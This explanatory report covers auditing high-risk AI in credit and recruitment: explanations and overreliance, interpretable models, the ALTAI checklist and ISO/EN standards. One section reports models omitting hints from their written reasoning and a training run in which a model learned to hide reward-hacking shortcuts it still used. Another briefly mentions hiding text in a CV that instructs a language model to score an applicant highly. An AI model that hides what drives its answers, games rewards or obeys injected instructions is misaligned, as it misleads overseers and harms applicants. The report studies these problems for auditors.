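Even a faithful explanation may not help a loan officer notice a wrong score. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and the teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence level.

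*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), by Schoeffer and colleagues, describes a task closer to recruitment. Participants identified people's occupations from short biographies, with an AI's recommendation and the words that had influenced it highlighted. The explanations did not help them distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Participants overrode more recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and clearly linked to gender, but tended to accept such recommendations, including wrong ones, when the words looked relevant. A recruiter might therefore trust a biased tool because its explanations seem relevant to the job.

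Explanations can help if they make the AI's answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people were asked to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. Similarly, a loan officer can check a reported missed payment against the credit file, but has no record against which to check a contribution of −1.2 to the score. An explanation for staff should therefore include the facts behind the score.

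These experiments mostly used online participants with little at stake. Experienced loan officers might do better, or they might do worse after reviewing many applications. An auditor can ask the provider to test the actual screen with the kind of staff who will use it.

### Should high-risk systems use interpretable models?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are the wrong solution for high-stakes decisions because they can't be completely faithful to the original model. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model for 90 percent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 percent, and a refused applicant can't tell which group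 they are in.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income and payment history. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, contestants had to build an opaque model of loan repayment and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

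Schnurr argues that opaque models often owe their accuracy to complex patterns, and that a simpler model typically loses some of that accuracy. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also accept a trade-off between performance and transparency. Neither source refutes the FICO result, which concerned one data set, and the size of the loss may differ between lenders. Even a small loss can matter, because a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy means 500 more wrong decisions over 100,000 applications.

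The provider can measure the loss in accuracy by fitting an interpretable model to the same data and comparing the errors. Annex IV already requires the provider to document its main design choices and the reasons for them. For a credit-scoring system with a few dozen inputs, an auditor should expect to see this comparison, and a provider that can't show a clear advantage has little reason to use the opaque model. The case for an interpretable model is weaker when the system reads CVs or other free text, because simple models then have no ready-made inputs like income.

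An interpretable model doesn't guarantee good oversight either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing the workings also made them worse at noticing a large mistake, apparently because of information overload. A lender that shows loan officers the formula therefore still needs to test whether they catch errors. The findings don't undermine Rudin's argument about faithfulness, and an auditor with time and test data may benefit from the detail that distracted the participants.

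### Language models that write their own explanations

A recruitment tool built on a large language model can produce a fluent explanation of its ranking. Many such models also generate written reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is itself an output of the model and may leave out what influenced the answer, so auditors cannot assume it shows how the model reached its conclusion.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints about the correct answer to questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now well behind the best available, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

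Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high mark in training without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the decline in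 mentions. The run was small and not part of any released Google model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same thing could happen with a recruitment tool. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning applicants' ages, the model may learn to leave age out of its reasoning but still use it in the ranking. An auditor should ask whether anyone trained the model on the content of its reasoning, and treat reasoning that never mentions age as weak evidence that age played no part. A better test is to submit the same CVs with different graduation years and see whether the ranking changes.

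## What does the ALTAI checklist ask, and what can it show?

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is a voluntary questionnaire that organisations use to assess their own AI systems. It is four years older than the AI Act and covers many of the same subjects. A provider that completes it makes many written claims about its system, and an auditor can ask for the evidence behind each one.

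### From the 2019 guidelines to the 2020 checklist

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. Their third chapter contains a first version of the assessment list.

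The Commission piloted that version from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The group received comments through 50 in-depth interviews with selected companies, two public questionnaires and an online forum. It then shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and separated legal obligations from recommendations, according to AI HLEG's website *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (AI HLEG, 2020), on 17 July 2020. A research team in Cork built an online version.

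### The seven requirements

| Requirement | Main subjects | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Over-reliance, people's ability to intervene | Have the people overseeing the system had "specific training on how to exercise oversight"? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, fallback plans | "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" (Did anyone attack it on purpose to find weaknesses?) |
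| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data | "Did you consider the impact of the AI system on the right to privacy"? |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Can you "trace back which data was used" for a certain decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias, accessibility, consultation | "Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?" |
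| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy use, jobs, democracy | "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?" |
| Accountability | Auditability, risk management, redress | "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?" |

Some of these questions are much easier to satisfy than others. An organisation can truthfully say that it "considered" privacy after a five-minute conversation, but it must have carried out an attack on its own system to say truthfully that it did.

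The traceability questions also cover whether the organisation can identify the model or rules behind a decision and whether it has "adequate logging practices". ALTAI doesn't define "adequate", so a log without the parser version could pass, although an auditor would need that version to replay a decision.

ALTAI has only two questions about explainability. The first is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" and the second is whether the organisation continuously surveys users to find out if they understand the decisions. ALTAI calls the people affected by decisions "subjects" rather than "users", so on a literal reading an employer could answer yes to both questions without explaining anything to a job applicant. The introduction to these questions, however, says that affected people must be able to understand decisions as far as possible in order to contest them.

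Besides the question in the table, the auditability part asks whether the organisation has mechanisms that make an audit easier, such as records of how it developed the system and where the training data came from. Both questions concern whether an audit is possible. A later question asks whether the organisation has planned for outside guidance or third-party audits. ALTAI's glossary defines an audit as an independent examination, so an organisation that completes the checklist for its own system has not audited it, even by that definition.

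### Who answers, and what the online tool returns

*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* counts 63 questions in ALTAI, many with sub-questions. AI HLEG recommends that the team completing the list include developers, data scientists, procurement officers, legal staff, managers and the front-line staff who will use the system. The team should first assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, for which ALTAI offers sample questions. The team may then skip questions that don't fit the system or add its own.

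In the online tool, some questions only collect a description of the system, some generate recommendations, and others ask the team to rate how well the organisation meets a requirement. The tool returns a list of recommendations and a spider chart with one axis for each of the seven requirements. Both are confidential. AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI* states that the results are "solely meant to help you identify the areas of improvement".

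ALTAI has no pass mark, and it's hard to see how it could have one. The same list serves hospitals, carmakers and employers, and each can drop questions, so equal scores need not mean equal quality. The group guarantees nothing about systems assessed with ALTAI, and the 2019 guidelines already stated that completing the list is not evidence of legal compliance.

### Three answers about a recruitment tool

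Suppose the provider of a CV-scoring tool has to say whether it tested for specific target groups. It could write, "Yes, fairness is central to our development process," but an auditor couldn't check that. A better answer would be: "Yes. Report F-9 of 3 May covers version 3.2 and 2,000 past applications. The tool recommended 34 percent of applicants under 50 and 24 percent of older ones. Our limit is a gap of five points, so this version fails." An auditor can check that answer against the report. Both answers are yes, even though the second reports a serious problem and a provider giving the first may have found none because it hardly looked.

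ALTAI also asks whether the organisation has procedures to prevent users from relying too much on the system. The answer "Yes, a recruiter always makes the final decision" doesn't show how much the recruiter relies on the system. It would be more useful to report the results of a trial, for example that in April eight recruiters each reviewed 50 CVs, ten of which had deliberately wrong scores, and caught 46 of the 80 errors. If the provider kept the materials, an auditor could repeat the trial with other recruiters. The auditor could also ask why the provider considers 34 missed errors acceptable.

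The provider could answer the question about independent audits by saying that it welcomes them, or by citing a clause in its sales contract that lets an auditor chosen by the employer test the released version and see the test data within ten working days. The auditor can read the clause and then try to use it. Trying it matters if the tool depends on another company's language model, because the provider can't grant access that it doesn't have itself.

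*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence that a healthcare project could attach to each requirement. The list includes reports of simulated attacks, records linking data to models and outputs, results by patient group, and a register of risks. It also includes a bias-monitoring plan, which shows only what the organisation intends to do, so an auditor would still have to distinguish plans from results.

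### What happened when projects used it

A low ALTAI score may lead to little change. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, a system that estimates people's ages from dental X-rays. Its developers scored it lowest on human agency and oversight, and on societal and environmental well-being. For the first, they added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, since dentists make the decisions. For the second, they judged the environmental impact negligible but thought user training needed more attention. They saw no need for changes under the other five requirements because AgeX was only a research prototype. The disclaimer may be sensible, but it doesn't show that a dentist would notice a wrong estimate.

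A voice assistant for factory workers at the appliance maker Whirlpool also scored lower on those two requirements than on the others, and the online tool gave no recommendations for either. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* suggests that the scores may partly reflect the questionnaire, since some questions don't apply to every field and sometimes none of the answers is accurate. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the lowest score marks the weakest part of the system.

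A system can also meet an ALTAI requirement and still not be ready to deploy. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reports on a system for reading X-rays whose interface told specialists clearly that they were seeing a model's prediction and a generated explanation. The researchers concluded that this met ALTAI's requirement on human agency and oversight. They then asked the specialists how far they trusted the results, found that trust was too low, and sent the system back for improvement instead of deploying it. Low trust doesn't prove that the system was inaccurate, but the researchers discovered the problem by asking users, not by reviewing the interface against the checklist.

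The questions fit some fields better than others. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system under development. They found it largely applicable but thought the project could disregard some parts on human agency and transparency. A recruitment tool would need those parts most. They asked for versions suited to each industry and stage of development, and for fewer repeated questions. A later adaptation, *Self-Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Musch, Borrelli and colleagues, 2025), sorts new questions by the AI Act's risk levels and includes short sets on hiring and credit.

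*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* gives a more favourable account, reporting that partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, found the tool reliable and easy to use. This suggests that the tool is convenient, but to show that it is reliable in the stricter sense, separate teams would have to assess the same system and reach similar answers.

*Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of ten developers and data scientists from a European project that builds models for diagnosing and treating Parkinson's disease. The respondents rated how important each ALTAI topic was. With "low" scored as 3.3 and "high" as 10, accuracy, privacy, explainability and auditability were among the topics that averaged between 7.1 and 8.4. Effects on society and democracy averaged 4.7, and they considered environmental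 well-being unrelated to the project.

Traceability scored only between 5.0 and 5.8. This is odd, because ALTAI presents traceability as a way to make a system auditable. The developers apparently valued the possibility of an audit more than the records an auditor would use. The survey had only ten respondents, all from one project, so this may not hold elsewhere, and Saad and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also acknowledge that they surveyed no patients, carers or clinicians, who might have ranked the topics differently.

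The same project could not fully test for bias by ethnicity or income, a limit that no questionnaire can remove. ALTAI includes questions about bias testing, but data protection law and ethics rules prevented or discouraged the team from collecting the ethnicity and income data this requires.

### Criticisms and the case for the defence

*The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023), the main review of ALTAI, raises the obvious objection that organisations assess themselves. The review examined the tool but did not study its users. It found that ALTAI doesn't show how much each question counts towards the score or how written answers are used. Saad and colleagues still called the scoring opaque in 2026.

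ALTAI also doesn't weight its questions by risk. Radclyffe and colleagues compare a system that allocates aircraft seats with one that helps to fly the aircraft, which need different levels of control. The fundamental rights assessment, where a failure could matter most, doesn't count towards the score. An organisation also can't see how it compares with similar ones, and a start-up may look bad beside a multinational even if its controls suit its size.

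Affected people have little part in the process. ALTAI includes questions about whether the organisation consulted them on the meaning of fairness, and whether they can report problems and obtain redress, but the organisation answers on their behalf. For example, a recruitment company can report that it has a complaints address without checking whether any rejected applicant has ever received a reply.

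ALTAI's security questions are dated. They list three kinds of attack on a model: corrupting its training data, disguising inputs, and extracting information from it. They don't mention prompt injection, such as hiding text in a CV that tells a language model to give the applicant a high score. *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ALTAI overlooks 69 percent of known AI security vulnerabilities.

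AI HLEG wanted the questions to encourage "thoughtful reflection" inside organisations, and would answer most of these criticisms by saying that it never offered a certificate. Radclyffe and colleagues accept that ALTAI moved the debate from principles to procedures, and they call its recommendations invaluable for organisations that don't know where to start. *E-LENS* (2025), by contrast, says that ALTAI lacks actionable recommendations. Early in the Parkinson's project, the questions prompted the developers to discuss fallback plans, accessibility and the ethics of giving people a risk score, which is some evidence that they do encourage reflection.

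This defence holds as long as the results stay inside the organisation. A team looking for its own weaknesses has little reason to inflate its answers. Once a company shows its spider chart to customers, it gains from answering generously, and the lack of thresholds and outside checks becomes a defect. Radclyffe and colleagues want organisations to publish and compare results eventually, which would require independent assessors to check the answers.

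An auditor can still use a completed checklist to see which risks the organisation had identified by a given date, which questions it skipped, and who took part in the assessment. The auditor can also ask what the organisation did about each recommendation it received.

### What the AI Act requires beyond ALTAI

The AI Act turned much of the 2019 guidelines into law. ALTAI has questions related to each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, but the Act is more specific.

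| AI Act requirement | What ALTAI asks | What the Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Did you define risks and keep measuring them? | Tests against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Data (10) | Are the data current, complete and representative? | A duty to identify gaps in the data and how to address them |
| Technical documentation (11) | Did you document particular tests and processes? | One file with the contents listed in Annex IV |
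| Logs (12) | Is logging adequate? | Automatic recording for three stated purposes |
| Information for deployers (13) | Did you tell users about the purpose, limits and error rates? | Instructions with prescribed contents |
| Human oversight (14) | Who oversees the system, and can they stop it? | Measures in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Do you monitor accuracy and plan for failures and attacks? | Accuracy figures declared in the instructions |

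ALTAI also asks whether the organisation can tell when a system has changed enough to need a new safety review. This resembles the Act's rule on substantial modifications. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes that rule, the conformity assessment and monitoring after release as the three parts of the Act's control over changing systems.

ALTAI has no questions about the quality management system, the formal steps from the conformity assessment to registration, or the reporting of serious incidents to authorities. It sets no period for keeping records and has no equivalent of the right to an explanation in Article 86. It only recommends an assessment of fundamental rights, which Article 27 makes compulsory for certain deployers.

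In other respects, ALTAI is broader than the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, with questions on carbon emissions, the loss of workers' skills and effects on democracy. These questions still have a use because the Act's recitals encourage organisations to apply the 2019 guidelines voluntarily.

The Act's wording is still fairly general, which is a common problem with regulation. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review of research on regulatory compliance in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge named the abstractness of regulations. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by dividing each legal requirement into smaller ones and matching these with technical or organisational checks drawn from standards and recognised practice. An assessor then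 has a specific check to carry out, instead of relying on a provider's answer about whether it did enough.

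## Which ISO/IEC and European standards can an audit use?

Standards can supply the criteria for an audit, but many of them cover the organisation rather than the AI system. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work. For example, it may require a lender to have a procedure for testing models before release. To certify the lender, an auditor checks that the procedure exists and that staff follow it. To test a particular credit model, an auditor runs the model or recomputes its results and compares them with a requirement, such as a maximum error rate. A certified lender can still release a bad model, because its procedure may allow large errors.

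The two most relevant finished standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European EN 18286, are both management-system standards. The European standards that would help an auditor judge the AI system itself are still drafts. In all these texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an organisation can fail an audit only on the "shall" sentences, unless it has promised to follow the recommendations too.

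### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO and IEC published 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, in the order that ISO uses for all its recent management-system standards:

- Clause 4, context: the organisation decides which of its AI activities the management system covers.
- Clause 5, leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
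- Clause 6, planning: the organisation assesses its AI risks, chooses measures against them, and plans how to assess the effects of its systems on people and society.
- Clause 7, support: it provides staff, skills and documents.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the plans and repeats the assessments when something significant changes.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors results, conducts internal audits and reports to management.
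- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and their causes.

Annex A lists 38 controls (specific measures for managing AI risks) in nine groups. For a credit model, an auditor would look first at those on the quality and origin of data, testing, technical documentation, event logs and suppliers. Most of them require a process and leave the result to the organisation. For instance, one control requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, but 42001 sets no maximum error rate.

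An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It chooses those that match its risks, checks its choice against Annex A for omissions, and writes a *statement of applicability* that lists the controls and gives reasons for including or excluding them. A lender that buys its credit model might exclude the controls on development. An auditor should then ask whether the lender retrains the model on its own customers' data, because retraining is a form of development.

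ISO itself doesn't certify anyone. Independent certification bodies do, in a three-year cycle:

1. In stage 1, the certification body reads the organisation's documents and judges whether it is ready for a full audit.
2. In stage 2, its auditors interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. The organisation must correct any serious failures before it gets the certificate.
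3. At least once a year, the auditors return for a shorter surveillance audit.
4. Before the certificate expires, they audit the whole management system again.

In July 2025 ISO and IEC published 42006, which sets requirements for the certification bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, and adds rules on what auditors must know about AI and how much time they need for an audit. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against both standards. Companies were obtaining 42001 certificates before 42006 existed, so a bank whose supplier presents one should ask whether the certifier is accredited for AI management systems.

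### What a certificate shows about one credit model

Suppose a lender is about to release version 5 of its credit model and shows an auditor its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor first checks the scope, since the certificate may cover only the lender's customer-service chatbot. If the scope includes credit scoring, the certificate is evidence that the lender had a working procedure for testing and approving models when the certifier last visited. But the certifier examined only a sample of records and may have visited before version 5 existed.

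The lender's procedure blocks a release if the model's rate of wrongly refusing women exceeds its rate for men by more than ten percentage points. Version 5 has a gap of nine points, so the lender followed its procedure and the certifier has no grounds to object. An auditor whose criterion is a gap of at most five points must fail the same model. These results don't conflict, because the certifier checked whether the lender followed its own procedure, not whether the gap was within five points.

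The certificate still helps the auditor find evidence. If the lender's procedure requires a signed test report for each version, the auditor can ask for the version 5 report, and its absence would itself be a finding. The auditor can also ask who chose ten points and why.

### How EN 18286 differs

Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system. Providers hoped to use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet this requirement, but the European Commission found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differ fundamentally from the Act's. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, therefore wrote EN 18286.

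ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation normally judges against its own objectives. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses 200 recent immigrants a year. The lender loses little business and may never receive a complaint, so the risk to its objectives is small, but the harm to the people refused could be serious. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on people, but it gives them more freedom than the draft does to decide how much those effects count.

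| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| Purpose | To manage AI responsibly while pursuing the organisation's objectives | To comply with the AI Act |
| Choice of measures | The organisation selects controls and justifies exclusions | The provider must address every requirement that applies to it |
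| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, for the provisions in Annex ZA |

The draft defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements. This definition is narrower than the one in ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, which also includes customers' expectations. A recruitment tool that broke the Act's rules on data would not meet the draft's definition, even if employers were very happy with it.

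The draft covers a system's life, from design, data management and testing to suppliers, changes, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. It also requires a written compliance strategy, in which the provider must choose how to show that it meets each essential requirement, such as human oversight or accuracy. The provider can use harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), other standards or its own solutions. An auditor can learn from the strategy which criteria the provider has set itself and where it has relied on its own judgement.

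The draft also separates verification from validation. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets a specified requirement. Validation also covers whether that requirement is adequate for the intended purpose. If a provider's limit is ten percentage points and the gap is nine, the model passes verification. For validation, the provider has to show that ten points is an acceptable limit for lending decisions, a question the 42001 certifier had no reason to settle.

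For risks to fundamental rights, the draft suggests that the provider consult people who might be affected, test the system in real conditions, or have independent experts review it. But these suggestions are in a note, and the annex on consultation is informative, meaning it contains guidance but no requirements. A provider could probably conform without consulting any of the people affected, such as loan applicants. The final text may differ on any of these points.

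### What the citation gives a provider

CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Companies could buy and follow the standard before that date, but only the citation gives them a presumption of conformity.

If a provider follows a cited standard, an authority presumes that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise, so the provider doesn't have to prove this from scratch. The provider can lose this advantage if it writes the required procedures but ignores them, because the presumption depends on what it does in practice. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses its own approach must explain how that approach meets the Act.

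Each harmonised standard has an Annex ZA, a table that matches its clauses with the provisions they are meant to cover. The presumption of conformity covers only those provisions, because the standards committee wrote the clauses, and the Commission assessed them, for that purpose alone. For example, the data management clause in EN 18286 supports the duty to have a process for managing data, but it does not establish that the training data meets Article 10. A provider can follow an orderly process and still use data that leaves out half of its future applicants. A separate standard is supposed to cover the data itself.

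EN 18286 helps the provider of a credit model with one of the three checks in internal control, the check on the quality management system. The provider still has to judge from the technical documentation whether the model meets Articles 9 to 15, and no cited standard helps with that yet. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard especially to Article 17 and says that it "changes everything", but the change for this provider is more modest.

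The legal basis is also a little unclear. In its 2025 request for the standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. Yet the Commission discussed ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible source of presumption for Article 17, and it cited EN 18286. A provider should therefore check the text of the Implementing Decision and Annex ZA, rather than a summary, before relying on the presumption.

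Banks need EN 18286 less than other providers do. Article 17 lets financial institutions fulfil most of the quality management duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law. They must still meet the Act's own requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. A software company that sells credit scores to banks normally can't use this exception.

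### The other standards

A standard whose number begins with "prEN" is a European draft. In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service described all the requested standards for high-risk systems except EN 18286 as still in development.

| Standard | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Draft, sent to national bodies for comment in May 2026 |
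| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, open for comment from May 2026 |
| Further work in the prEN 18229 series | Accuracy and robustness, among other subjects | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias | In development |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing the impact of AI systems on people and society | Published in 2025; guidance |
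| ISO/IEC 12792 | A common list of the information that makes an AI system transparent | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Aims and methods of explaining AI systems | Published in 2025; technical specification |

EN 18286 also uses the definitions of risk and harm in CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026). Auditors can already use the drafts to draw up questions, but it would be unwise to make one the pass criterion in a contract, since CEN-CENELEC can still change the text.

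ISO/IEC 42005 helps an organisation decide when to assess a system's impact, whom to involve and what to record, including intended and unintended uses, the people affected, and possible benefits and harms. A lender could use it to do the impact assessment that 42001 requires, and much of the same material would help with the fundamental rights assessment under Article 27. Because 42005 is guidance, an auditor can't fail a lender for departing from it, but can ask, for example, why the lender left out people who share a bank account with the applicant.

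ISO/IEC 12792 gives auditors and providers a shared vocabulary for requesting information about a system, its models and its data sets. This helps auditors make precise requests, because a provider can answer a vague request for "information on the data" with a paragraph. The standard doesn't specify which items a provider must disclose to whom. TS 6254 describes what different audiences want from an explanation and which methods could serve them. It can help an auditor judge whether the provider chose a suitable method, but only tests on the model can show whether the resulting explanations are faithful. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still developing, and it has a lower status than a full international standard.

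None of these three gives a presumption of conformity, because the Commission hasn't cited them. Neither does ALTAI, which is not a standard.

The best-known American alternative is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", for example, an organisation should evaluate a system for fairness and bias and document the results. The framework is free and voluntary, NIST offers no certification against it, and it has no legal effect under the AI Act. An auditor can draw good questions from it, especially on measurement, but needs another source for pass/fail thresholds.

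### Late standards

The quality of the drafts caused some of the delay that made CEN and CENELEC miss their 2025 deadlines. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The European Commission reports that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures that October. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes how small groups would finish the delayed drafts and how a standard could be published without a formal vote. Skipping the vote saves months but removes national standards bodies' last chance to reject a text. Using small groups also favours the few experts who can join at short notice. EN 18286 still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026.

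If the standards don't arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Guidance would help credit and recruitment companies but give them no presumption of conformity.

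All providers of biometric systems will need a notified body if no further standards or common specifications are available by December 2027, because EN 18286 doesn't cover the requirements for the system itself.

### Can a standards committee settle questions of rights?

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about how these standards are developed. When Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry, she observed that the standards bodies would have to make discretionary choices about fundamental rights, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

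One such choice is how large a gap in wrongful refusals between women and men to allow. If a committee sets the limit at five percentage points, private experts decide how much unequal treatment is tolerable. If the committee only requires providers to set and justify a limit, each provider decides.

The Commission answers that lawmakers set the essential requirements, while the committee works out the technical details. European Commission (2025) concedes that fundamental rights are a new challenge for product-safety standards, but points out that its request to CEN and CENELEC called for expertise in fundamental rights and that groups such as Equinet, the network of equality bodies, take part. The Commission also reviews each standard before citing it. Afterwards, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

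These safeguards can stop a bad standard, but they don't determine who should choose a fairness limit. The Commission accepts that it can't rewrite technical content that complies with the law, and limits of five and ten points might both comply. Its review checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is hard to see how a committee could do both when setting a fairness limit. Process standards such as EN 18286 mostly avoid the problem by letting the provider set the limit, so supervisors and courts will probably have to judge limits case by case.

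### Industry's weight in the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wants the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients.

The European Commission replies that the work needs people with technical knowledge from industry, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because the Commission has no official statistics and a headcount doesn't measure who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting. Outsiders can't check the figure either, because the membership list omits professional affiliations and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing them.

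There is better evidence that other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC helped to shape EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives such organisations modest grants. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, for standards on all subjects, not just AI.

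In April 2026 Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require the standards bodies to be more open. She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the bodies accountable and reviews their standards meaningfully, but urges it to press them for more transparency. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether the committee is balanced.

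### Paying to read the rules

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell EN 18286, as they do other standards. Although the standard has legal effects, a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what the provider's quality management system should contain would normally have to buy a copy.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards requested in that case. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. But it says a standard gains that status only when the Commission cites it, and that the duty therefore doesn't cover drafts or committee minutes. It also says that releasing these documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

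Since 14 October 2026, this reply no longer applies to EN 18286. Anyone refused a loan, or an organisation acting for them, has a strong case for getting the text free from the Commission. For standards still in preparation, the Commission points out that anyone can comment on the draft during the public enquiry. However, outsiders can't see the earlier discussions in which the committee decided what to leave out.

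## How is an audit before deployment carried out?

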